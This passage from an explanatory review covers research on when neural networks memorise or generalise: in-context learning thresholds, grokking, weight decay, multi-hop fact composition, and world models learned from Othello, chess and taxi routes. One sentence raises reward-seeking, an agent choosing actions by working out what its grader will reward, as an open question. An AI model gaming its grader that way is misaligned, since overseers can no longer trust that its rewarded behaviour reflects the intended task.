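The lower threshold, at about 94 chains, depends on which circuit forms first. Above the threshold, the counting circuit forms after about the same amount of training regardless of K, since it stores nothing about individual chains. The recognition circuit takes longer to form as K grows.

The circuit that gets ahead also tends to suppress the other. Gibson and colleagues treat the network's output as a blend of the two circuits' predictions. Training increases the share of whichever circuit currently predicts better, and that circuit then receives more of the weight updates. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit prevails, even if the other would eventually have reached a lower loss. At K = 94, some copies of the network formed the counting circuit early and others never formed it, though the copies differed only in their random starting weights.

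Two interventions support this explanation. In one, Gibson and colleagues slowed the counting circuit by making the first attention layer learn to attend to the previous state at a tenth of the original speed, and the threshold roughly doubled. In the other, they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

They also explain why the counting circuit forms so reliably, even though each of its two parts is little use without the other. Weak statistical patterns in the data push training towards both parts. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous state helps a little on its own. When Gibson and colleagues removed this pattern from the data for a simplified transformer, attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first,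 as their equations predicted.

### The limit on storage

The counting circuit leads early in training, but the recognition circuit eventually takes over at values of K where it can reach a lower training loss. Gibson and colleagues found that the time this takes grows steeply with K. Their fitted curve goes to infinity at about 7,000 chains, and close to that value, halving the remaining distance roughly quadruples the time.

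A second measurement gives a similar figure. When trained on more than about 256 chains, the network memorised only some of them, and the share it memorised fell as K rose. A linear extrapolation puts that share at zero near 5,000 chains. Both figures are extrapolations, and the training loss was still slowly falling in these runs, so the network might still switch to memorising very late in training.

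Limited capacity is a plausible cause. A ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities and the network has about 90,000 weights, so 1,000 chains have as many free probabilities as the network has weights. To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues built a simplified version of the recognition circuit and varied its parts. Removing one hidden layer from the final block, which turns the task vector into predictions, cut the threshold to about a tenth of its original value. Adding a layer to the block that encodes pairs of states made almost no difference. Retrieving a chain's probabilities seems to be harder for the network than recognising the chain.

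### Trading fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a more general explanation that does not depend on particular circuits. They trained transformers on linear regression, on a classification task and on a task with coloured balls, in which the network sees balls from one of K urns and predicts the colour of the next. In all three, they describe the network's output as a blend of a memorising and a generalising predictor. The weight on the memorising predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

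η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (C_mem^β − C_gen^β)

When η is zero, the two predictors have equal weight. A positive η favours memorising. The terms have the following meanings:

- N is the number of training steps.
- ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. It measures how much better memorising fits the data.
- C_mem and C_gen are the complexities of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate them by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and measuring the size of the result. C_mem grows with the number of tasks, because the data include every stored task.
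- α, β and γ are constants that they fit to the network's behaviour. α reflects how inefficiently the network learns from each new sequence, β how strongly it favours simple solutions, and γ the overall strength of the evidence.

At the start of training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, so the network favours the simpler, generalising solution. The evidence for the memorising solution then builds up until it outweighs the extra complexity. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

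N* = [ln 2 × (C_mem^β − C_gen^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Adding training tasks increases the numerator of this fraction. It can also decrease the denominator, because the two predictors become more alike as the training tasks fill the space of possible tasks. The exponent magnifies both effects. If α were 0.5, for instance, doubling the fraction would quadruple N*. In an experiment of fixed length, this steep rise would look like a threshold, because beyond some number of tasks the experiment would end before the switch.

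The formula predicts the networks' behaviour well. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted its three constants on some combinations of task number and training time, then used it to predict the networks' outputs for other combinations. They repeated this for 72 variations of network and task, with 11 training runs each. In linear regression, the predictions accounted for an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the outputs. The formula also correctly predicted that behaviour would change fastest near the switch and that N* would grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, though the last two observed switches departed from the predicted curve.

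The measure of complexity is the weak point, since a program's compressed size may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a transformer to implement. In three of the classification settings, the two predictors had nearly the same measured size when there were few tasks, yet the networks were strongly biased towards memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues got a good fit in those settings only after multiplying the generalising predictor's size by five.

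Wurgaft and colleagues also measured the distance from both ridge regression and the memorising predictor in regression networks that had trained on 256 or 512 tasks and still generalised after 100,000 steps. The networks were approaching both predictors, but the memorising one faster. If the distance from ridge regression falls from 10 to 8 while the distance from the memorising predictor falls from 30 to 20, the network has moved closer to ridge regression but, on balance, towards memorising. Raventós and colleagues had claimed that, past the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression, but they based this on the distance from ridge regression alone.

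Wurgaft and colleagues think all these networks would probably memorise eventually, but they did not see this happen in those runs, which were shorter than the earlier ones and used far fewer than 16,384 tasks. In some of their other experiments, networks stopped approaching the memorising predictor before reaching it. Gradually lowering the learning rate, the size of each weight update, sometimes removed this plateau, but small changes to the training set-up brought it back. The evidence does show that a network can approach ridge regression throughout a run while also learning to memorise.

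### Speed, complexity and capacity compared

These explanations make different predictions about what moves a threshold. Gibson and colleagues slowed the counting circuit without changing the loss or the complexity of any ideal predictor, and the lower threshold doubled. The complexity formula doesn't predict this, although refitting its constants might account for it. The formula also gives a single blend for each combination of task number and training time, but copies trained on 94 chains split into two groups. The race between circuits therefore explains the results near the lower threshold better.

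Complexity is more useful for predicting when a network that generalises will start to memorise. Transient generalisation also appears in the balls-and-urns task, where the network has one layer and no induction head, so this effect cannot depend on the circuits that Gibson and colleagues found. The two explanations overlap because a network with more tasks to store has more to learn, which is probably one reason memorising slows as K grows.

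A network's capacity matters when training is very long. A predictor with unlimited memory would always have a lower loss on the training chains if it recognised them. The complexity formula therefore implies that every network eventually memorises, unless the losses of the two predictors become practically equal. However, a real network may lack the capacity to memorise the chains. Experiments can't distinguish a network that will memorise very late from one that never will.

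All three explanations treat memorising and generalising as separate solutions. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), the generalising solution is approximately an unfinished version of the memorising one. Training always moves the network towards the memorising solution, but the network learns the simplest parts first, and those parts alone come close to the generalising solution. In linear regression, this could happen because the generalising solution, ridge regression, needs only the average and spread of the tasks, which are roughly the same in a limited set of training tasks as in the full distribution. Memorising also requires the exact position of each task. On this account, transient generalisation is a form of underfitting, which Raventós and colleagues had tried to rule out by training for longer.

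The circuits for Markov chains do not fit this account well, because counting and recognising use the second attention layer in different ways. But when Gibson and colleagues blocked the counting circuit by making that layer average over the whole sequence, a wide enough network still passed through all four phases. The recognition circuit can therefore generalise by itself if it has enough capacity and is trained on enough chains. Whether the generalising solution is an early stage of memorising or competes with it seems to depend on the architecture.

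### From invented tasks to natural data

In these experiments, researchers can change the number of tasks while keeping the network, the training method and the total amount of data the same, so any change in the outcome comes from the number of tasks. Researchers can rarely do this with natural data, because a more varied collection of text usually differs in many other ways too.

The threshold values do not carry over to other settings. They range from about 94 Markov chains to more than 16,000 regression tasks, and they shift with network size, weight decay and the amount of training. Applying them to language would first require deciding what counts as one task in a collection of text, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to do so. The number of tasks may also be the wrong measure of diversity. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026)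 defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy, roughly the directions in which they vary. With enough diversity of this kind, networks can generalise to regions where the training distribution has no tasks.

Most of the tests for generalisation were milder than that, because researchers drew the new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. A network that passes such a test has learned to solve linear regressions in general but may fail on curved relationships. The experiments also don't show what effect a greater variety of reinforcement-learning environments would have, such as whether it would encourage reward-seeking, in which an agent chooses actions by working out what its grader will reward.

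Unlike most of these training sets, natural data also have a few very common tasks and many rare ones. *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos* (2023) points out that video, like text, has the properties that Chan and colleagues found to matter: related items appear in clusters, most items are rare, and the same object can have several names. When Chan and colleagues trained networks on such data, the networks memorised the common items and used the context for new ones. A language model may likewise memorise its most common tasks and generalise on rarer ones, so a single threshold might not describe the whole model.

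## Experiments on training length, model size and the order of examples

In the experiments on the number of tasks, networks trained for a long time tended to end up memorising, because that gave the lower training loss. In many other problems, memorising and learning the structure can both fit the training data perfectly, so something else in the training process must determine which one a network does.

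Training length, network size and the order of examples can change how soon a network reaches a solution or which solution it reaches.

### Memorising first and generalising much later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. They trained on part of each table and tested on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol with no visible relation to the others, so a network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it.

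In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a network trained on half of the equations in a division table got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalising before 100,000 steps and took almost a million to get nearly all the other equations right. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

Smaller training sets lengthened the delay between memorising the training examples and generalising. When networks learned a table for combining permutations from 25 to 30 per cent of its entries, each percentage point removed raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. With large training sets, accuracy on the training entries and the held-out entries rose almost together. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, networks needed less than half as much data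 as with most other changes to the training method.

On some tables, the networks did not generalise in the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y, they failed to do so even after memorising up to 95 per cent of the table.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. They found that it had learned to place the numbers on circles and add them as rotations.

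In addition modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The same sum can be done by rotation on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, where the number n sits at mark 14 × n, going round as often as necessary. The number 100 sits at mark 44 and 50 at mark 22, so rotating by both amounts leads to mark 66. This is where 37 sits, because 14 × 37 = 518 = 4 × 113 + 66. The next number, 38, sits 14 marks further on.

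The network does this with sines and cosines. It represents n as cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2π × 14/113, and combines two numbers with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for sines. It then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. On this dial alone, 37 scores 1 and 38 scores 0.71, so the right answer does not stand out much. The network uses five dials, with multipliers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 38 would score −1.97.

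The evidence for this account is strong. Five cosine terms explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose significantly, and when they kept only those five, it fell by 70 per cent. The circle represents how all 113 numbers relate, and the same few operations work for every sum. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

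Nanda and colleagues also tracked the five frequencies through training, counting in epochs, which are complete passes through the training data:

- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training sums without using the frequencies.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, its loss on both training and test sums barely changed. But removing the frequencies did more and more harm to its training answers, so it was gradually switching to the circles.
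- From 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrank sharply as the network shed its memorised answers, and it began to get new sums right.

The sudden improvement was therefore the end of a gradual process. For thousands of epochs, the network had learned much of a general method but still did badly on new sums, because the memorised answers interfered.

### Why smaller weights can favour the general method

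The network's training loss was already very low when it switched, so something else must have caused the switch. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the general method gets the same results with smaller weights.

A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Once it has every training answer right, it can still lower the loss by increasing all its scores, which makes it more confident. The usual way to do that is to increase the weights. Weight decay pushes in the other direction, because training now minimises

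L + ½αP²

where L is the loss on the training examples, P is the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. If the memorising circuit needs a weight norm of P = 2 and the general circuit needs only P = 1 for the same scores, the penalty for memorising is four times as high. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. In a simple simulation with these values and a slower-learning general circuit, the test loss stayed high for a while and then dropped. When the researchers raised the general circuit's P to 4, that circuit never developed. When both circuits learned at the same speed, there was no delay.

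The amount of data matters because the memorising circuit has to store every extra example, while the general circuit already gives the right answer to it. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on sums with random answers, which can only be memorised. With more examples, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that relied on the circles did not. The general method should therefore become more efficient than memorising once the dataset passes a critical size.

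If so, a network that has learned the general method should lose it when its training set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training them on small subsets of those sums. The networks kept their accuracy on the remaining sums when the subset was large enough, but accuracy fell to nearly zero with smaller subsets, and the transition between these outcomes was sharp. They named this loss of accuracy ungrokking. The second stage contained no new examples that could have overwritten what the networks had learned.

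As predicted, the transition came at the same subset size whatever the strength of the weight decay. Stronger weight decay penalises both circuits more, so it speeds up the switch without changing which circuit is more efficient. On this account, the amount of data determines which solution a network finally reaches, and the strength of weight decay affects how soon it gets there.

They also trained 200 networks from scratch, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, to look for ones that would end up with a mixture of memorising and generalising. At least six settled at middling accuracy on new sums. Others stayed at that level for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

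### Grokking without weight decay

The main weakness of this explanation is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in the best-known run of Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent alone may also tend towards efficient circuits, though more weakly. But the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not generalise without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting).

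*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces this difference to rounding errors. In the 32-bit format used in the paper, adding less than about one eight-millionth to 1 leaves it unchanged. After a network has memorised its training set, most of each update only makes its scores larger. Eventually the term for the right answer is so large that adding the terms for the wrong answers doesn't change it. The computer then calculates a loss of exactly zero for that example, and the right answer stops contributing to the weight updates. If this happens to enough examples, learning stalls.

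Small training sets are easier to memorise, so the stall comes earlier, sometimes before the network improves at all on new examples. Weight decay can prevent the stall by keeping the scores small.

Prieto and colleagues tested this on a simple feedforward network trained without weight decay on 40 per cent of the sums modulo 113. The network stayed at chance on new sums with the standard calculation, but it generalised with a modified calculation that avoids the rounding errors, while its weights grew substantially. It generalised quickly, without first overfitting, when they blocked the part of each update that only increases the scores. The delay also disappeared when they gave each number a short binary code instead of its own separate symbol, which made the sums harder to memorise.

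Grokking therefore does not require the weights to shrink. The ungrokking results still stand, because those networks did have weight decay, but weight decay can't be the only thing that favours a general solution. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had already shown that the delay before generalisation is not limited to arithmetic, by inducing it on images, language and molecules.

Work from 2026 mostly confirms that weight decay affects the timing. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) points out that some changes to the weights don't affect the model's answers on the training data, so only weight decay drives them. For weak weight decay, Kim derives a delay proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay and β the momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Measured delays in modular addition followed this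 formula.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula to 384 configurations of a feedforward network and found that weight decay had a weaker effect than Kim reported. Doubling the weight decay would cut the time to generalise by about 36 per cent under Kataria's formula, whereas it would halve the delay according to Kim.

Weight decay may also affect whether a network still generalises late in training. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that test accuracy dropped substantially when training continued long after grokking, and that weight decay reduced the drop in a feedforward network. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes a similar collapse in transformers, which also depended on weight decay. A network that has found a general method can apparently lose it even if its training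 data stay the same.

### Combining stored facts

Arithmetic tables follow a single rule, but much of what a language model has to learn consists of arbitrary facts, which it can only memorise, and rules for combining them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied both in an invented world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 atomic facts such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". An inferred fact combines two atomic facts, as in "Barack's wife was born in 1964".

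The training set contained all 40,000 atomic facts and a random sample of the inferred facts that follow from 95 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent appeared only on their own. The researchers then tested an eight-layer transformer on new combinations of facts from each group, and it had to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

When the training set had 7.2 inferred facts per atomic fact, the network had learned it after about 14,000 steps. It then got at most 9.2 per cent of the new combinations from the first group right, but after about 50 times as many steps it got almost all of them right. It got none of the combinations from the second group right, even after two million steps.

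The ratio of inferred to atomic facts had a large effect on how soon the network generalised. At a ratio of 18, it scored 96.7 per cent on new combinations before it had finished learning the training set. Adding entities while keeping the ratio the same did not have a similar effect.

Circuit efficiency may explain this. At a ratio of 7.2, a network that memorises everything about the first group has to store 311,600 facts, of which 38,000 are atomic and 273,600 inferred. A network that combines facts by rule needs at most two copies of each atomic fact, or 76,000. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so the rule keeps the same relative advantage. Raising the ratio increases only the total for memorisation. Wang and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data is critical, not its size. Composition and size are hard to separate in an arithmetic table, because the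 set of numbers is fixed and every extra equation increases the amount of storage the rule saves.

To find out why the second group failed, they replaced activations at different layers and observed how the answer changed. The network looks up the first fact in its lower layers and has identified Michelle by layer 5. It then looks up Michelle's year of birth in the upper layers. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order and each has its own weights, so this second step needs a copy of the fact in the upper layers. Training stores a copy there only for facts that served as the second step in some training example, and no fact in the second group did.

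In another experiment, the network had to say which of two people was older, and it succeeded even with ages that had never appeared in a training comparison. Comparison works differently because looking up one person's age doesn't depend on looking up the other's. The network therefore does both look-ups in its lower layers and compares the results in the upper ones. Every age is stored in the same place, whether or not it appeared in a training comparison.

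If the problem is where the network stores facts, letting the upper layers use the facts stored in the lower layers should help. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share their weights with the first four. The network then learned to combine facts from the second group too, though this took much longer than with the first group. The standard network had learned a real rule, but the rule worked only on facts it had practised using as a second step. Testing only new combinations from the first group would not have revealed this limit.

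It is less certain what changes inside a network during this long training. Wang and colleagues infer that their network first recalled most inferred facts directly and later built the two-step circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examined transformers that share weights between layers and found the same reasoning path before and after grokking, at least for questions like those in training. In these networks, grokking seems to connect more of the memorised facts to an existing path. The difference in architecture may explain the disagreement.

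The two solutions can also coexist. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained a language model from scratch on an arithmetic task in which 5 per cent of the training answers were wrong. On those examples, the early layers computed the right answer and the later layers replaced it with the memorised wrong one.

### Larger networks

A larger network can store more answers, but it also tends to learn faster, which could help it either memorise or generalise. To separate these effects, Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on half of a division table and measured how long each size took to generalise. They also trained the same networks on random answers carrying the same amount of information, to measure how long memorising alone took.

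The smallest networks learned neither the training examples nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalised with no delay, including some with more than enough capacity to memorise the training set. Above a certain size, networks memorised first and generalised later. This delay appeared near the size at which memorising random answers became faster than learning to divide. Across ten tables, the predicted and observed sizes had almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.988, although the observed size was typically about a third smaller than predicted.

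Song and Ye found that memorising time depends on f, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Memorising took about 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs, or about 3,100 epochs at f = 0.5 and 190 at f = 0.25. Doubling the size of a network at f = 0.5 therefore made memorising about 16 times faster, but only about halved the time to generalise, according to their other fitted formula. The networks memorised first only when they had enough capacity to do so and memorising was faster than generalising. Size affected whether they memorised first, but both the networks that did and those that didn't ended up generalising.

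Larger networks also generalised sooner in other experiments on such tasks. In Kataria's fit, doubling a network's width made generalisation about 1.2 times faster, while doubling the data made it about four times faster. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that larger networks also needed less data to generalise. When Wang and colleagues enlarged their fact-combining network, it needed fewer training steps but otherwise behaved the same.

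Size can also affect the final result. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained models of different sizes on the same 310,116 facts from a real knowledge base, then tested them on missing facts that follow from the others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The training loss fell steadily with size, but after long training, the loss on missing facts was lowest at an intermediate size.

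Many of the larger models matched the best result at some point in training and then lost it by overfitting, so the apparent effect of size depended partly on when training stopped. This complicates the simpler view in *Too Big to Think* (2025), which found that small models extrapolated arithmetic rules while larger ones tended to memorise, and attributes the difference to capacity. We cannot tell from a large network's size alone whether it will memorise early and then generalise, as in the division experiments, or generalise and then overfit, as with the knowledge base.

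### Easy examples first

A curriculum might help most when a task consists of steps that a network could learn separately. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the fact-combining task to longer chains, with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, with 20 relations such as "teacher", and varied the number of training questions:

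| Steps in the question | Training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 200,000 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 100% |

Each extra step multiplies the number of possible questions by 20. This growth seems to be the main obstacle, because 20,000 questions were enough for four-step chains when Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps. Even two million questions cover only an eighth of the 16 million possible ones, so the successful networks were not just recalling answers.

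The networks needed significantly less data when they were trained on shorter questions first and longer ones later. Mixing in the shorter questions from the start gave only modest gains, so the order mattered, not just the presence of easy examples. This is probably because the networks find the people in a chain in successive layers, and short questions train the early look-ups before later ones depend on them. Even with this curriculum, the amount of data needed grew steeply with the number of steps.

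These results do not show whether the curriculum led to a different solution or to the same one sooner. Most runs lasted 20,000 steps and the longest lasted 40,000, whereas the two-step network of Wang and colleagues needed roughly 700,000 steps to generalise at its lower ratio of inferred facts. So some of the networks that failed without a curriculum might have succeeded with much longer training.

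The ungrokking experiments give clearer evidence that order can change the final solution. Networks trained first on every sum, and then on only 800 to 1,000 of them, still got about 70 per cent of the other sums right. A network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 sums to reach the same accuracy. On the small subsets, the networks that started with the general method also ended with a lower training loss than networks trained from scratch, so training from scratch had missed a solution that fitted the training data better.

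Developers could not copy this curriculum when data are scarce, because its first stage included the sums that the researchers later used as a test. The experiment also shows a risk in narrowing the data towards the end of training. When the final subset was small enough, the networks lost the general method they had all started with.

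## Sequence models trained on games and street routes

Board games and street networks are much larger worlds than an arithmetic table, but people know their rules exactly, so researchers can compare what a network has learned with the truth. In most of the experiments below, a transformer trains only on lists of moves, without any picture of the board or the streets, and must predict the next move.

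### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player has to know the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5". On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a copy without any games that began with it. The copy's error rate was still 0.02 per cent, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

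They also trained probes to read each square from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares. Small neural networks used as probes had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent, but probes that powerful might have computed the board state themselves instead of reading it from the activations.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had used the wrong labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. To get the colour, a probe would have to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified about 99.5 per cent of squares correctly.

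To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of mistakes was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can produce, the edited network averaged 0.06 mistakes, and it can't have stored responses to those boards during training. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit that added one vector at each layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found the board layout in all seven language models they trained on Othello.

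### An accurate board from local rules

The 2024 investigation that called this network a bag of heuristics examined how it computes the board. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes one of the network's rules. If the last move was A4 and B4 and C4 hold discs, a particular unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule applies regardless of who owns B4 or C4, so other rules sometimes have to outweigh it.

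These local rules are compatible with the probe and edit results, because neither kind of test depends on how the earlier layers computed the board state.

The architecture may explain why the network uses so many rules. A person can follow a game by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do this, and a game can last 60 moves. The network has only eight layers, so it has to work out most of the board in parallel.

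The network also seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often identifies all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than it identifies the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough by then, because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Yet edits to the network's internal representation of the board still changed its late-game predictions as expected, so it was still using that representation.

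The network represents the state of the board well, but it seems to compute how moves change the board using many special-case rules.

### Random games and expert games

Li and colleagues trained another copy on games from Othello championships. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best probes misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares. Vafa and colleagues later replaced about one in ten of each network's moves with another legal move chosen at random. The network trained on random games still completed 97 per cent of games legally, but the championship network completed only 5 per cent.

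These results suggest that models learn the rules better from random play than from expert play. But the random collection had about 180 times as many training games, so its size could also explain the difference.

A chess experiment that compared random and high-quality games in equal numbers gave results less favourable to random play. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained networks on several collections of games and made each network play Black against opponents that tried to induce an illegal move. With 500,000 training games each, the network trained on random games eventually made an illegal move in 95 per cent of games against a random opponent, compared with 82 per cent for the network trained on high-quality games. More data helped with both kinds of game.

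The strongest opponent chose whichever legal move made the network most likely to reply illegally. It defeated a network trained on 10 million random games in 97 per cent of games, but one trained on 16 million human games in less than 40 per cent. When games began with 60 random moves, it defeated the network trained on human games 86 per cent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that this network had seemed sound mainly because its moves tend to bring games back to familiar positions. Even so, the results give no sign that training on random games produces a sounder chess network.

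The decoded board also seemed to matter less to the networks' predictions in chess. When an opponent that targeted the decoded board forced one of the networks trained on the largest collections into an illegal move, the decoded board usually showed that the move was illegal, so the prediction had not followed it. But Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where the network may have finished using the board, so earlier layers may still depend on it.

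### Testing a street map through its routes

For the Manhattan experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave transformers an origin, a destination and a list of turns in eight compass directions. They used three kinds of route:

- *Shortest paths* between the start and end points of real taxi trips.
- *Noisy shortest paths*, which are the shortest after random changes to the lengths of the streets, as if there were traffic.
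- *Random walks*, which start at a random intersection and take a random legal street at each step. The destination is wherever the walk ends.

All three networks passed the usual tests. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. On new trips, 97 per cent of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible.

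Vafa and colleagues wanted tests that covered more than the next turn. Their compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones after each. They sampled 30 continuations after the first route, then checked whether the network gave every turn in them a probability above 1 per cent after the second. If any turn fell short, the network failed that pair. The shortest-path network passed in 10 per cent of cases, the noisy one in 5 per cent and the random-walk one in 50 per cent. In Othello, the network trained on random games passed in 98 per cent of cases and the championship network in none.

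A companion test checks whether the network can tell two states apart, using continuations that are legal from one but not the other. The random-walk network recognised nearly all of these continuations, while the other two networks recognised less than a quarter.

The detour test replaces some of the network's turns with other legal turns during a ride, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When random legal turns replaced 10 per cent of the network's turns, the shortest-path network completed 8 per cent of rides and the random-walk network completed all of them. In the hardest version, which replaced 75 per cent of turns with the legal turn the network rated least likely, the random-walk network completed about half of its rides.

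Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their procedure kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, adding a false street only when a route was impossible without one. Even the random-walk network's map contained many impossible streets, including some labelled north-west that ran east. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the network had not recovered the street map.

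### An accurate map in the same network

Beckmann and colleagues averaged the random-walk network's activations at each intersection, which gave every intersection a characteristic direction. They then identified the taxi's position on new rides by finding the average closest to the network's activations. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this was right at least 90 per cent of the time.

The network uses these directions to choose turns. Suppose a taxi is one move from its destination and must go north, while from another intersection the same destination is one move east. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction for the taxi's real position and added the one for the other intersection. In 93 per cent of 200 such cases, the network then chose the move that would have been correct from the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8 per cent of cases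 when they used random intersections.

The activations also contain the links between intersections. Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict which intersection a move in that direction would reach. For intersections left out of the probes' training, the probes predicted the right destination for 89 per cent of legal moves, including moves the taxi did not take. This is stronger evidence of a relational world model than the network's ability to track the taxi's position.

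The network chooses among legal turns using a representation of the bearing to the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. On trips of at least 18 moves, removing the compass cut the share that reached the destination from 94 to 23 per cent, but more than 99 per cent of moves remained legal. The network therefore combines a map with a rule of thumb for using it, which is to head towards the destination.

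### Why the network loses its place

The network has directions for 4,516 intersections, but most of the variation among them fits into 244 dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes activating one feature to partly activate others.

Suppose the signal for the taxi's true intersection has a strength of 500, and the direction for another intersection has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the true one's direction. The other intersection then gets a signal of 0.65 × 500 = 325, and noise would have to add more than 175 to make it the strongest. If the true signal weakens to 360, the other falls to 234, and any noise above 126 is enough. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection.

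Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. If the network confuses two of them, it still produces a legal turn, and it can usually recover its position from its record of recent turns.

The serious errors mostly come late in rides that are still far from their destination. The trips used to reconstruct the map were typically 32 moves long by the shortest route, compared with 9 in training. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the destination made up 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of rides on the longer trips. However, 57 per cent of departures from the street map happened in these states, where the signal for the true position is unusually weak.

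The compression test seems to have mostly detected errors later in the ride, after the two routes being compared had ended. Beckmann and colleagues examined 94 pairs of routes that failed the test, and in every pair the network had the right intersection at the end of both routes. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the share of pairs that passed fell from 98 to 17 per cent.

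Strengthening the correct position signal after every move raised success in the hardest detour test from 63 to 72 per cent. A weak position signal therefore causes some of the failures. More than a quarter of rides still failed, either because the repair was too crude or because something else was also going wrong.

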